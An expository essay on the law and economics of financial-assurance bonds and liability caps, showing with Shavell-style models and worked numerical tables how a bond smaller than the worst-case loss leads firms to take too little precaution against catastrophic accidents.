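# Bond size and precaution: how capped liability weakens the incentive to prevent catastrophe

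## Bonds, liability and the incentive to take care

A bond is money that a firm pledges before starting a risky activity and forfeits, in whole or in part, if the activity causes harm. Governments ask for bonds because some firms can do far more damage than they can pay for. Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets runs a chemical plant where the worst accident would do $2 billion in damage. That accident would bankrupt the firm, which would lose $100 million, the same amount it would lose if the damage were $200 million or $20 billion. A better safety system would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1 percent to half a percent. On average, the public would gain $10 million a year, but the firm would gain only $500,000. If the system costs $1 million a year, a firm that considers only its own finances won't install it.

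Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm a court could hold it liable for. Familiar examples are firms that operate oil wells, fuel tanks or mines. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may also be judgment-proof.

Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal depends on the conduct of an agent it cannot fully observe. The principal is the public, or a regulator acting for it, and the agent is the firm. The public wants the firm to take precautions, meaning whatever the firm spends to make harm less likely or less severe (writers on accident law mostly say "care"). An inspector can measure the wall of a tank but will find it much harder to learn whether the night shift reads the gauges. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the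 economics of accident law, gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A regulator cannot enforce a rule about conduct it cannot see, but it can make the firm pay for the resulting harm and let the firm choose its precautions. This works only if the firm has enough money to pay.

### What a firm owes and what it can lose

Write x for the cost of precaution, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of precaution, and L for the loss, the full harm to society if the accident happens. Where the harm could vary, the worst-case loss is its largest possible value. More precaution lowers p(x), but by less and less. Efficient precaution, x*, is the level that minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of precaution plus the expected harm. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, works through a case with a loss of 100:

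| Care | Cost of care, x | Accident probability, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is efficient. High care prevents more accidents, but it costs 3 units more than moderate care and reduces expected harm by only 2. This assumes everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they weigh a 10 percent chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 10.

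Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A firm that can pay then bears the full cost in the "Total" column and chooses moderate care out of self-interest. A negligence rule makes it pay only if its care fell short of a legal standard. If courts set the standard at moderate care, the firm will meet it, since spending 3 and owing nothing is cheaper than an expected bill of 15. So in the simplest model both rules produce efficient precaution, a result Shavell credits to Brown (1973).

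A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, but a court applying negligence must also work out x* and establish what the firm did. The negligence standard therefore leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe, which is a serious weakness when the important precautions are hidden.

The two rules also differ in their effect on whether an activity goes on at all, which is a separate decision from how much care to take. Suppose the activity in the example above is worth 8 to its owner. With moderate care it costs society 13, so it should stop. Under strict liability the owner faces the full 13 and stops. Under negligence the owner spends 3 on care, owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, and carries on. Shavell shows that the same problem arises when firms sell products. Under negligence the price of a product covers the cost of care but not the remaining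 expected harm to strangers, so customers buy too much of it even when the firm takes the right amount of care.

All this assumes a defendant who can pay the full loss. A firm's choices depend on its exposure, E, the amount the firm itself would lose in an accident. Exposure counts the bond and the firm's other reachable assets once each. If the firm with $100 million puts $60 million of it into a bond, it still stands to lose $100 million. The bond is still useful because it makes that $60 million harder to hide or spend.

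A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a party must pay for one accident, so even a wealthy firm can owe less than the loss. In the United States, for example, the Price-Anderson Act limits the nuclear industry's liability and requires reactor operators to carry insurance. A liability shield goes further and removes liability for a whole class of harms if the firm meets stated conditions.

Limited liability also protects shareholders, who lose no more than their shares even though victims can take what the company owns. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, quotes the legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman, who note that if a hazard takes years to appear, shareholders can wind up the company and share out its assets before anyone sues. Firms can also keep little cash in the business or move assets abroad. Boyd cites work by Ringleb and Wiggins, who compared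 the number of small American firms in 1967, before strict liability for such hazards was routine, with the number in 1980. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by 20 percent. Other causes could have contributed over those thirteen years, but the comparison suggests that being judgment-proof is partly a choice.

### Forms of financial assurance

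Financial assurance is any arrangement that secures money in advance to pay for harm. US law requires it for landfills, oil tankers, offshore platforms, underground fuel tanks, mines and nuclear plants, among others, and usually lets the firm choose the form. How each form affects the incentive to take care depends on who pays first and who finally bears the cost.

| Form | Who pays first | Who pays in the end |
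|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The firm, from money it has already handed over | The firm |
| Trust fund | The trustee, from the firm's contributions | The firm, and the public if the fund is still short |
| Letter of credit from a bank | The firm, or the bank if the firm defaults | The firm, as far as the bank can collect; the bank bears the rest |
| Surety bond | The firm, or the surety if the firm defaults | The firm and anyone else who promised to repay the surety; the surety bears the rest |
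| Insurance policy | The insurer, whether or not the firm is solvent | The insurer, up to the policy limit; the firm bears premiums and any deductible |
| Parent-company guarantee | The firm, or its parent if the firm cannot pay | The firm or its parent |
| Self-demonstration (the firm passes a test of financial strength) | The firm | The firm, or the public if the firm has failed by then |

Cash is the safest of these for the public. A trust fund can be nearly as safe once it is full, but *RCRA Financial Assurance*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's training material on hazardous-waste sites, describes funds that operators fill in instalments, and an accident may happen before the fund is full. Self-demonstration is popular with firms because they pay no outsider for it, but it is the weakest form. Boyd reports the US Coast Guard's warning that a company can run down its assets without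 the agency knowing. If the money is missing, local communities, taxpayers and the environment bear the cost of work the operator left undone, as Mackie and Besco (2020) point out about energy projects in *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations*.

Surety bonds are easy to confuse with insurance, partly because insurance companies sell both. A surety bond has three parties: the firm, the body that demands the bond, and the surety. (Surety lawyers call the firm "the principal", the reverse of economists' usage.) If the firm defaults, the surety pays or gets the work done, then seeks repayment from the firm. *Surety in the 21st Century* (Gibson, Kahn and McGovern, 2020) describes the indemnity agreement behind a typical construction bond. The contractor and related companies sign it, and in most cases so do the main shareholders, possibly with their spouses.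 The surety may take security over the contractor's property, and it vets the contractor much as a bank vets a borrower. According to a law firm's note, *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance*, the surety takes a loss only if the firm fails to perform and neither the firm nor the other signatories can repay.

An insurer normally has no such claim on its own client. Subrogation lets an insurer sue whoever caused the loss in the client's place, but only if that party is a third person to whom the insurer owes no duty. The judges took this rule from the treatise *Couch on Insurance* in an opinion posted by the West Virginia Judiciary (2023).

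A surety bond leaves the loss with the firm, as far as the firm can bear it, while insurance shifts it to the insurer up to the policy limit. Insurance therefore creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. An insurer can counter this by charging careless clients more, if it can identify them. Boyd notes that insurers price according to each client's risk, whereas a surety mainly prices the chance that the client goes bankrupt and charges a simple percentage of the bond's face value. The distinction is less clear in practice, and courts in some American states treat sureties like insurers.

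A surety bond does not by itself solve the problem of the $100 million firm. A surety that wrote a $2 billion bond could recover at most $100 million from the firm, and would in effect be guaranteeing a $1.9 billion loan that the firm could not repay. A sensible surety would refuse, or would want collateral from the owners. Only collateral or indemnities from the owners would increase what they stand to lose.

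### Where the worst-case bond came from

The proposal to set a bond at the worst case came out of ecological economics. In the early 1970s the economists Edwin Mills and Robert Solow had separately suggested a "materials-use fee". The buyer of a potentially harmful material would pay up front the environmental cost of disposing of it in the most harmful way. Buyers who disposed of the material properly would get money back, as with a bottle deposit.

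Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, extended the idea to activities that nobody has tried before. He worried about "Thalidomide-type" surprises. Without a record of past outcomes, nobody can assign probabilities to future ones, so Perrings had the regulator use what he called the focus loss, roughly the worst outcome that people find believable. The bond would depend on the sum of the expected harm from the familiar parts of the activity and the focus loss from the new parts. The regulator would revise the bond as evidence came in.

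Keeping a bond in place costs the firm r per dollar, which gives it a reason to pay for research that might reduce the bond. Perrings showed that a profit-seeking firm would keep spending until another dollar of research saved only a dollar of expected bond cost. A high enough bond would also delay the activity, because the firm would wait until it expected to make a profit after paying for the bond. But Perrings recognized that research paid for by a firm tends to understate the harm.

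Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed that a firm pay directly for damage already known to follow from its work. The firm would also post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest potential damage, held in an interest-bearing account. The scheme would move the burden of proof from the public to the firm, which would get the bond back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the damage had not happened and would not happen. If the damage did happen, the bond would pay for repairs and compensation.

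Two years later Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, added some practical details. They allowed refunds in portions as the firm ruled out the worst outcomes, and they wanted a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes over how much to return. Their main precedent was the Miller Act of 1935, which requires construction contractors on US federal projects to post performance bonds. A surety usually charged between 1 and 5 percent of the bond's amount. They answered the objection that worst-case bonds would favour large businesses by saying that this was the desired effect, since a business that cannot carry the financial responsibility should not be passing the possible damage on to the public. For the $100 million firm, that probably means closing the plant or selling it to a richer owner.

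They also thought tying up the money would cost little on average, because the bond earns interest. That is hard to believe for a firm that would have to raise twenty times its own worth, and cost is one reason regulators seldom require bonds that large.

Costanza and Perrings based the size of the bond on the worst case because nobody knows how much harm a new activity might cause. In a 1986 model of judgment-proof parties, Shavell formalized a different argument from accident law, that a firm takes too little care when it stands to lose less than the harm it can do. This argument would hold even if everyone knew exactly how large the loss would be.

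### Compensation and deterrence

A bond can ensure that victims are compensated, and it can deter the firm from causing harm. People who argue for bonds often have both in mind, but a bond can achieve one without the other.

After the US government required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, most states set up public funds to help them comply. Boyd explains that the funds were financed by gasoline taxes, which did not vary with an owner's safety record. The funds provided money for clean-up, but owners saved nothing by being careful. Retroactive liability similarly fails to encourage care, because it can make a firm pay for pollution from years ago, when the firm could not have anticipated the bill and so had no reason to take precautions because of it.

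A rule can also deter harm without compensating victims. Shavell observes that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused, and victims bore their own losses, both sides would have the right incentives to take care and to limit risky activity.

Deterrence depends on whose money pays for the harm. If the government set aside $2 billion of its own money for the chemical plant's neighbours, they could count on full compensation, but the firm would still have only $100 million to lose and would still turn down the safety system.

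## Why a bond smaller than the loss produces too little precaution

The owner of the $2 billion chemical plant turned down a safety system because it compared the price with its own savings and ignored the savings to the public. A firm can make the same comparison for each extra dollar of safety spending, and this gives a formula for how much precaution it will take under a bond of any size.

### The last dollar of precaution

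Efficient precaution, x*, minimises x + p(x)L. Write −p′(x) for the fall in accident probability that one more dollar of precaution brings about. (The minus sign is there because p′(x), the rate at which the probability changes, is negative.) That dollar prevents −p′(x)L of expected harm. Early dollars prevent a lot of harm and later ones less, so spending should continue until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm:

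−p′(x)L = 1

The firm also pays for the precautions, but in an accident it loses only its exposure, E. It therefore minimises x + p(x)E and stops where

−p′(x)E = 1

Suppose E is a tenth of L and the firm spends x* on precaution. Its last dollar prevents a dollar of expected harm, but the firm would have borne only ten cents of that harm. It therefore saves money by cutting precaution until another dollar would prevent ten dollars of expected harm. In general, the firm stops cutting when another dollar would prevent L/E dollars of expected harm.

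Once a firm takes any precaution, raising its exposure E leads it to take more, until E equals the loss L. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves this by differentiating the firm's condition. In the notation used here, precaution rises with exposure at the rate −p′(x)/(p″(x)E), where p″(x) is positive because each dollar spent on precaution reduces the risk by less than the one before. He also shows that the total cost to society falls as exposure rises to L. Raising exposure further has no effect, because a firm with $300 billion that does $100 billion of damage owes only $100 billion.

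A firm with little to lose may take no precaution at all. The first dollar spent on precaution reduces the risk most, and it is worth −p′(0)E to the firm. If that is a dollar or less, the firm spends nothing. Shavell rules this out in the 2005 article by assuming that the first bit of care is so effective that everyone with any assets takes some. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it is hard to defend for a firm that could lose only a tiny fraction of the harm.

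The result that precaution reaches x* only when E = L also depends on the firm being able to adjust its spending in small steps, and many precautions are all-or-nothing. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 15 percent to 10 percent. Someone with assets of 50 takes it because it lowers their expected liability by 2.50, but someone with assets of 49 doesn't because it would save them only 2.45. In this example, exposure to half the loss is enough to produce efficient care, and slightly less produces none. A large firm makes hundreds of safety decisions of different sizes, so the model in which spending varies continuously is probably the better guide to its overall spending.

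The idea predates the 2005 article. In *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), J. S. Summers analysed how limited assets affect care, using a model with risk-neutral injurers and no liability insurance. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) credits Summers and extends the analysis to risk-averse injurers and to insurance.

### A $100 billion accident

Suppose a project has one possible accident, which would do $100 billion of damage. If x million dollars are spent on precaution, the chance of the accident is p(x) = 0.02e^(−x/50). That chance is 2 percent with no precautions and halves with roughly every $35 million spent. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

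One more dollar of precaution lowers the probability at the rate 0.0004e^(−x/50). Multiplying that by E and setting the result equal to 1 gives the firm's choice:

x = 50 ln(0.0004E)

Here E is also in millions of dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. Substituting this x into p(x) gives an accident probability of 50/E. We assume for now that the bond is all the firm could lose.

| Bond | Precaution ($ millions) | Accident probability | Expected harm ($ millions) | Total cost to society ($ millions) | Firm's own expected cost ($ millions) |
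|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 0 | 2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| $10 billion | 69.3 | 0.5% | 500 | 569.3 | 119.3 |
| $25 billion | 115.1 | 0.2% | 200 | 315.1 | 165.1 |
| $50 billion | 149.8 | 0.1% | 100 | 249.8 | 199.8 |
| $100 billion | 184.4 | 0.05% | 50 | 234.4 | 234.4 |

Efficient spending on precaution, x*, is $184.4 million. With a $10 billion bond, the firm spends $115 million less, and the accident becomes ten times as likely. Expected harm rises by $450 million, nearly all of which falls on other people.

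If the bond is $2.5 billion or less, the firm spends nothing on precaution. With a $1 billion bond, for example, the first dollar of precaution would save the firm only 40 cents, so the chance of an accident stays at 2 percent, the same as with no bond. The bond would still give victims $1 billion they might not otherwise get.

As the bond falls further below the loss, the cost to society rises slowly at first and then steeply. Raising the bond from $2.5 billion to $10 billion saves society about $1.4 billion. Doubling it from $50 billion to $100 billion saves only $15 million, because a firm with $50 billion at stake has already taken the precautions that do the most good. The exact figures depend on the invented formula, but the curve generally flattens near E = L because, close to x*, cutting a dollar from precaution adds only slightly more than a dollar of expected harm.

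### Projects that should not go ahead

A firm that can't be made to pay for all the harm it causes also takes on projects that it should leave alone. In his 1986 paper, Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, only because it could never pay more than $100 million.

A project should go ahead only if it is worth more than x + p(x)L, but the firm goes ahead if it is worth more than x + p(x)E. Suppose the project with the $100 billion accident would earn $200 million before the costs of precaution and accidents. Even with efficient precaution, those costs total $234 million for society, so the project should not go ahead. A firm with full exposure would bear the whole $234 million and drop the project.

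With a $10 billion bond, the firm's expected cost is $119 million, so it goes ahead and expects to gain about $81 million. The bond leaves $450 million of expected harm uncovered, so society as a whole has an expected loss of $369 million.

An undersized bond can also make a good project harmful. If the project earned $400 million, it would be well worth doing with $184 million of precaution. A firm with a $10 billion bond would do it with only $69 million of precaution, and the total cost to society would be $569 million, more than the project earns.

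The closer a bad project's value is to its true cost, the larger the bond needed to stop it. The firm drops the $200 million project once the bond passes about $50 billion, though its precautions would still be somewhat too low at that point. To stop a project worth $230 million, just under its true cost, the bond would have to exceed $91 billion.

Inspectors can't fix this by enforcing the right precautions, as Shavell points out in discussing safety regulation. Suppose a regulator could force the firm to take efficient care by spending the full $184.4 million. With a $10 billion bond, the remaining 0.05 percent chance of an accident would add an expected cost of $5 million. The $200 million project would still earn its owner an expected profit of about $11 million, so the firm would go ahead with it even though it ought not to happen.

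### A bond paid from the firm's own assets

So far, the firm could lose only its $10 billion bond. Real firms usually have other assets, and a bond paid from assets that a court could seize anyway doesn't increase what the firm can lose, as with the $60 million pledged by the $100 million firm. A firm with $10 billion that a court could seize spends $69.3 million on precaution whether or not it posts that money as a bond.

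Shavell makes the same point about minimum asset requirements in the 2005 article. These requirements keep out people with too few assets but do not change how much care people take if they already have enough. He contrasts this with a 1995 model by Pitchford in which owners respond to the requirement by putting more capital into the firm, which then has more to lose and takes more care. A bond paid for with new money from shareholders works the same way.

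A bond paid from existing assets still helps if those assets might not be there after an accident. Suppose the firm has $10 billion but could move $6 billion of it beyond the reach of victims, so it stands to lose only $4 billion. It spends $23.5 million on precaution, and the chance of an accident is 1.25 percent. Depositing the full $10 billion as a bond before the project starts would raise its spending on precaution to $69.3 million and lower the chance of an accident to 0.5 percent, even though the firm is no richer.

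The firm might also lose the $10 billion through bad investments, without any dishonesty. If there is an even chance of this happening before any accident, and nothing else is available to pay claims, the firm expects to lose only $5 billion on average when an accident happens, so it spends about $35 million on precaution. Money already held by the regulator would not be lost in those investments.

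*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) studies firms that deliberately shield their assets from legal claims. Its opening example is New York City's taxis in the 1990s, when most of the city's 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance. The owners' main asset was the medallion, the licence to operate a cab, worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that accident victims who won in court could often collect little. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

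Their numerical example shows how the borrowing affects care. An owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn another $200 from the cab. An accident would do $1,000 of damage. Driving carefully takes effort that the owner values at $18, and it lowers the chance of an accident from 20 percent to 10 percent. This reduces the expected damage to society by $100, which is more than the $18 of effort, so the owner should drive carefully.

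If the lender has first claim on the medallion, victims can take only the $200 in earnings. Careful driving then saves the owner $20 on average, just enough to justify $18 of effort. But the owner can also borrow against the $200 and spend the loan. The owner then has nothing left for victims to take, so careful driving is no longer worth the effort. If the owner had first pledged the $200 to a regulator, no lender would have lent against it, and careful driving would still have been worth the effort.

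Like the taxi owners, other people and firms have arranged their assets to limit their liability. Che and Spier cite a 2003 survey of people with more than $1 million in personal assets, in which 35 percent had an asset protection plan, up from 17 percent three years earlier. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it to American refineries. These cases show that a firm's balance sheet can be a poor guide to its exposure, but not how much less care people took as a result.

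*Death of Liability*, a law article, compares liability to a poker game in which players can win without putting any chips in the pot. A bond makes a company put money at stake before it starts a risky activity. How much this adds to what the company stands to lose depends on how much it would have had at stake without the bond.

### When precaution uses up the firm's assets

A railway that spends a dollar on a crossing gate no longer has that dollar when victims sue. If an accident would bankrupt the railway anyway, the victims bear part of the gate's cost through lower compensation. The economist T. R. Beard pointed out in 1990 that this effect subsidizes precaution.

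Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, set out the argument in a simple form. A firm with assets A that spends x has only A − x left to lose, so it minimises x + p(x)(A − x). It stops where

−p′(x)(A − x) = 1 − p(x)

The right-hand side is the real cost to the firm of another dollar of precaution. It is less than a dollar because, with probability p(x), an accident happens and the firm would have lost that dollar anyway. Over some range of assets, this implicit subsidy can be large enough to make a firm take *more* than efficient care, so judgment-proof firms do not always take too little.

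This subsidy makes almost no difference to the $100 billion accident. For a firm with $10 billion in assets and no bond, it is worth less than 2 cents on the dollar. The firm spends $69.2 million on precautions instead of $69.3 million, because the spending also slightly reduces what it has to lose. A firm with just over $100 billion in assets would overspend by about $25,000. The effect matters more when accidents are common or when precautions would use up much of the firm's wealth. Shavell notes in the 2005 article that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, which makes it a weak objection for rare catastrophes.

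A bond also removes the effect from the part of the exposure it covers. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish firms that pay for precautions and damages from the same funds from firms that have separate funds for each. They put liability caps in the second group because a cap stays the same however much the firm spends on safety. A deposit already held by the regulator works like a separate fund for damages, so the simple condition −p′(x)E = 1 applies to it directly.

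### Strict liability and negligence

In all the examples about the $100 billion accident, the firm is strictly liable, so it pays whenever the accident happens. A negligence rule changes the result for some bond sizes. Shavell compares the two rules in Proposition 1 of the 1986 paper, assuming that courts set the legal standard at x*.

Under strict liability, parties with very few assets take no care, but above some level of assets, they take more care the more assets they have. Under negligence, parties below a critical level of assets take the same care as they would under strict liability, while parties at or above it fully comply with the legal standard. Shavell proves that this critical level is less than the loss, and that a party with that level of assets would take too little care under strict liability.

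Negligence does better in this range because a firm that complies owes no damages, whereas under strict liability another dollar of precaution only makes the payment a little less likely. A firm that could lose the full $100 billion spends $184.4 million to meet the standard and then owes nothing. If it falls short, its best option is to spend almost as much and also face about $50 million in expected damages. Complying costs much less, so it must still cost less when exposure is a bit below $100 billion.

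The advantage disappears when ignoring the standard would cost the firm no more than meeting it. Miceli and Segerson write the point where the two costs are equal as x* = x + p(x)A, where x* is the cost of meeting the standard, x is what the firm would spend on care if it ignored the standard, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, and A is the firm's assets. For the $100 billion accident, the costs are equal when the firm has $36.8 billion at stake, or about 37 percent of the loss (1/e). At that point, a firm would spend $134 million on care under strict liability but would jump to $184 million under negligence. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) reaches the same fraction in an example where precaution also reduces risk exponentially. The fraction would differ under other assumptions about how well precaution works.

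So a $40 billion bond would be enough for efficient precaution under negligence, but not under strict liability. A $10 billion bond would be too small under either rule. With that bond, under negligence, meeting the standard would cost the firm $184 million and ignoring it only $119 million.

Ganuza and Gomez propose lowering the standard of precaution for a firm in this position. With a $10 billion bond, the firm will spend up to $119.3 million to avoid liability. If the court requires $119 million of precaution, the firm complies and raises its spending by about $50 million. The chance of an accident falls from 0.5 percent to under 0.2 percent, and the total cost to society falls from $569 million to about $304 million, with the same bond. To set this standard, a court would have to know how much the firm could lose and how well its precautions work. Judges might also dislike a rule that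 requires less precaution from firms because they are poorer.

A negligence rule still misses precautions that a court cannot observe, and it still lets harmful projects go ahead, including the $200 million one, however large the bond is.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan raise the more basic objection that Shavell's model leaves out a defence. A negligent firm can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. Suppose the firm has a $50 billion bond and spends $149.8 million on precaution, which leaves a 0.1 percent chance of an accident. Efficient precaution would have lowered that chance to 0.05 percent. If the firm can prove which accidents were unavoidable, it pays for only half of its accidents, and its expected damages fall from $50 million to $25 million. Ignoring the standard then costs it about $175 million in all, less than the $184 million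 needed to comply.

They show that this holds at any exposure below the loss, as long as precaution affects only the chance of an accident and does not reduce what the firm has to lose. The firm then takes the same care under negligence as under strict liability, so negligence has no advantage. If the firm pays for precaution out of the same assets that victims would collect, negligence can produce less care than strict liability. How much this matters in practice depends on whether anyone can tell after a catastrophe what better precautions would have prevented. If courts usually can't tell and make the firm prove its case, Shavell's comparison should hold fairly well.

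### Precautions that limit the damage

Some precautions, such as containment walls, alarms and evacuation plans, make an accident less severe without making it less likely. A small bond does even less to encourage these than it does to encourage precautions that make an accident less likely.

Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 1 percent, and a $100 million containment system would cut the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion. The system would reduce expected harm by $800 million, so society should want it built. But a firm with a $10 billion bond and nothing else to lose would forfeit the whole bond in an accident with or without the system, so it gains nothing by building it.

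With $25 billion at stake, the firm could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it still wouldn't build the containment system. Without the system, its expected loss is 1 percent of $25 billion, or $250 million. With it, the firm spends $100 million and still expects to lose 1 percent of $20 billion, which comes to $300 million. The system pays for itself only when the firm's exposure passes $30 billion.

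Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the same pattern holds when a firm can choose any level of spending. If precaution affects only the size of the harm, the firm takes either efficient care or none. A $10 billion bond was enough to make the firm spend $69 million on reducing the likelihood of the $100 billion accident. With the same bond, the firm would spend nothing on containment, even if containment were the better use of the money.

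## When a bond as large as the loss restores efficient precaution

A firm that posts a $100 billion bond against a $100 billion accident will spend the efficient amount on precaution, $184.4 million. This assumes that the firm forfeits an amount equal to the harm it causes, and that someone always notices the harm and traces it to the firm. It also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral and knows how well its precautions work, and that the harm has a monetary value.

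The model also assumes that only the firm can prevent the accident. That is reasonable when the victims live downwind of a chemical plant, but less so when they are pedestrians, who can look before they cross. If drivers pay for all the harm they do, pedestrians have less reason to be careful. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan suggest adding a defence to strict liability for cases where the victim was negligent.

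### When the size of the loss varies

Suppose nine in ten accidents cost $10 billion each and one in ten costs $910 billion. The average loss is still $100 billion, so efficient precaution is still $184.4 million and the efficient accident probability is still 0.05 percent.

If a regulator left the bond at $100 billion, the firm would lose $10 billion in nine accidents out of ten and $100 billion in the tenth, an average of only $19 billion. It would spend $101 million on precaution, and the chance of an accident would be 0.26 percent, about five times the efficient level.

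The firm pays less than the average loss when the accident is small, and it cannot pay more than the average when the accident is large, because the bond is too small. Its payments can average $100 billion only if it can pay the full $910 billion in the worst case. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, prove this for any spread of losses. If the loss is L and the firm has a bond of B and nothing else to lose, it expects to pay the average of min(L, B), which is below the average of L whenever B is smaller than the largest possible loss. van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, find the same condition for firms that may have many accidents over the years. In their model, a firm chooses the efficient accident rate only if the firm is worth at least as much as the greatest damage one accident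 can do.

When the bond is already close to the worst-case loss, though, increasing it changes the firm's behaviour very little. Above $10 billion, each extra dollar of bond is at risk in only one accident in ten, so it adds ten cents to the firm's expected loss per accident. A $500 billion bond would bring the total cost to society within about $8 million of the minimum.

Taking all of a $100 billion bond after every accident, large or small, also produces efficient precaution. The table compares the possibilities.

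| Bond | What the firm forfeits | Average forfeiture per accident | Precaution ($ millions) | Accident probability | Total cost to society ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | The harm done, up to the bond | $19 billion | 101.4 | 0.26% | 364.6 |
| $500 billion | The harm done, up to the bond | $59 billion | 158.1 | 0.085% | 242.8 |
| $910 billion | The harm done | $100 billion | 184.4 | 0.05% | 234.4 |
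| $100 billion | The whole bond every time | $100 billion | 184.4 | 0.05% | 234.4 |
| $910 billion | The whole bond every time | $910 billion | 294.9 | 0.0055% | 300.4 |

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest call the fourth arrangement average compensation, because the firm pays the average harm for accidents of its type, whatever harm it did. They compare it with punitive damages, which could also make up for what the firm can't pay in large accidents by charging it more than the harm in small ones. Both work only if the firm can pay at least the average loss. Average compensation is easier to run, since a court needs to know only that average. To set the right punitive damages, the court would also need to know the harm in the case at hand, the full range of possible losses and how much the firm could pay.

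The drawback of average compensation is that a firm that pays $100 billion for every accident, whatever the harm, has no reason to keep an accident small. Suppose an emergency plan halves the chance that an accident becomes one that does $910 billion of harm, from 10 percent to 5 percent, preventing an average of $45 billion of harm per accident. A firm that posts a $910 billion bond and forfeits an amount equal to the harm it does would save the full $45 billion. With a $100 billion bond and the same rule, it would save $4.5 billion. Under average compensation it would save nothing, unless the court worked out a separate average for firms with emergency plans. This is a serious weakness for catastrophes, where much of the useful work may lie in stopping a bad accident from getting worse.

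### Harm that nobody traces to the firm

A firm that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may still not pay, because nobody connects it to the harm. If the chance of detection is one in four, a firm with a $100 billion bond expects to lose $25 billion per accident. It therefore spends $115 million on precaution, which leaves the chance of an accident at 0.2 percent, four times the efficient level.

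A bond equal to the worst-case loss is too small if the firm might not be caught, because what it forfeits when caught must also cover the accidents it gets away with. If q is the chance that someone detects a loss L and proves who caused it, a firm that forfeits L/q when caught expects to lose q × L/q = L, so its incentives are right again. For a $100 billion loss and a one in four chance of being caught, the firm would have to forfeit $400 billion.

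An earlier draft of the paper by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan lists several reasons why harm goes unpunished. Victims may be unable to identify who injured them. Diseases caused by toxic substances can take years to appear, which makes the cause hard to prove, and by then the deadline for suing may have passed. Some victims don't sue because a case would cost more than they could recover. Legislators have dealt with part of the problem through laws such as the US Superfund law, which can make a site's owner or operator liable for hazardous waste without proof of causation.

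Multiplying the forfeiture by 1/q is hard because a regulator has no record of undetected accidents and so has to guess q. The value of q also differs between hazards at the same plant, because everyone notices an explosion but a slow leak into groundwater may go unnoticed for decades. And a firm facing a $400 billion forfeiture has more reason to hide the evidence than one facing $100 billion.

The scheme that Costanza and Perrings proposed would avoid some of this, because a firm whose harm went undetected wouldn't automatically get its bond back. It would first have to prove that it had done no harm. But that can be very difficult to prove, so a careful firm might lose its bond as well.

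Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan showed that undetected harm and insolvency can lead to different behaviour. Economists had treated them as one problem, since in both cases the firm expects to pay for only part of the harm. A firm that often escapes detection expects to pay a fixed share of every dollar of harm, whereas a firm with limited assets pays every dollar up to its limit and nothing beyond it. This difference doesn't matter if precaution affects only the chance of an accident and the firm doesn't pay for it from the money that victims would collect. A one-in-four chance of detection then leads to the same precaution as a bond worth a quarter of the loss.

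The difference shows up when precaution limits the damage. The $100 million containment system described earlier cuts the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion in an accident that has a 1 percent chance of happening. A firm that has $25 billion at stake and is certain to be detected won't build it, because it would save only $50 million in expected payments. A firm with $100 billion at stake and a one-in-four chance of being detected will build it, because it would save $200 million.

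A firm with too little at stake and a chance of escaping detection may skip a precaution it would take if it had only one of these problems. With $35 billion at stake and certain detection, building the system saves the firm $150 million, so it builds it. With $100 billion at stake and an even chance of detection, building the system saves $400 million, so the firm again builds it. With $35 billion at stake and an even chance of detection, building the system would save only $75 million, so the firm doesn't build it.

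### Bonds that are too large

A regulator unsure of the worst case may set the bond too high. If the firm forfeits only enough to cover the harm it causes, the excess does not affect precaution, though the firm still pays the carrying cost. The incentive to take care becomes too strong only if the firm forfeits more than the cost of the harm.

Suppose again that an accident always costs $100 billion, and that the firm posts a $200 billion bond and loses all of it if the accident happens. The firm spends $219 million on precaution, and the total cost to society is $244 million, about $10 million above the minimum. With a $50 billion bond, which is too small by the same factor, the total is about $15 million above the minimum. The gap widens with larger errors. A forfeiture of ten times the loss wastes $70 million, while a forfeiture of a tenth of the loss wastes $335 million. If the forfeiture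 is k times the loss, the waste in millions of dollars is 50(ln k + 1/k − 1), as long as the firm takes some precaution.

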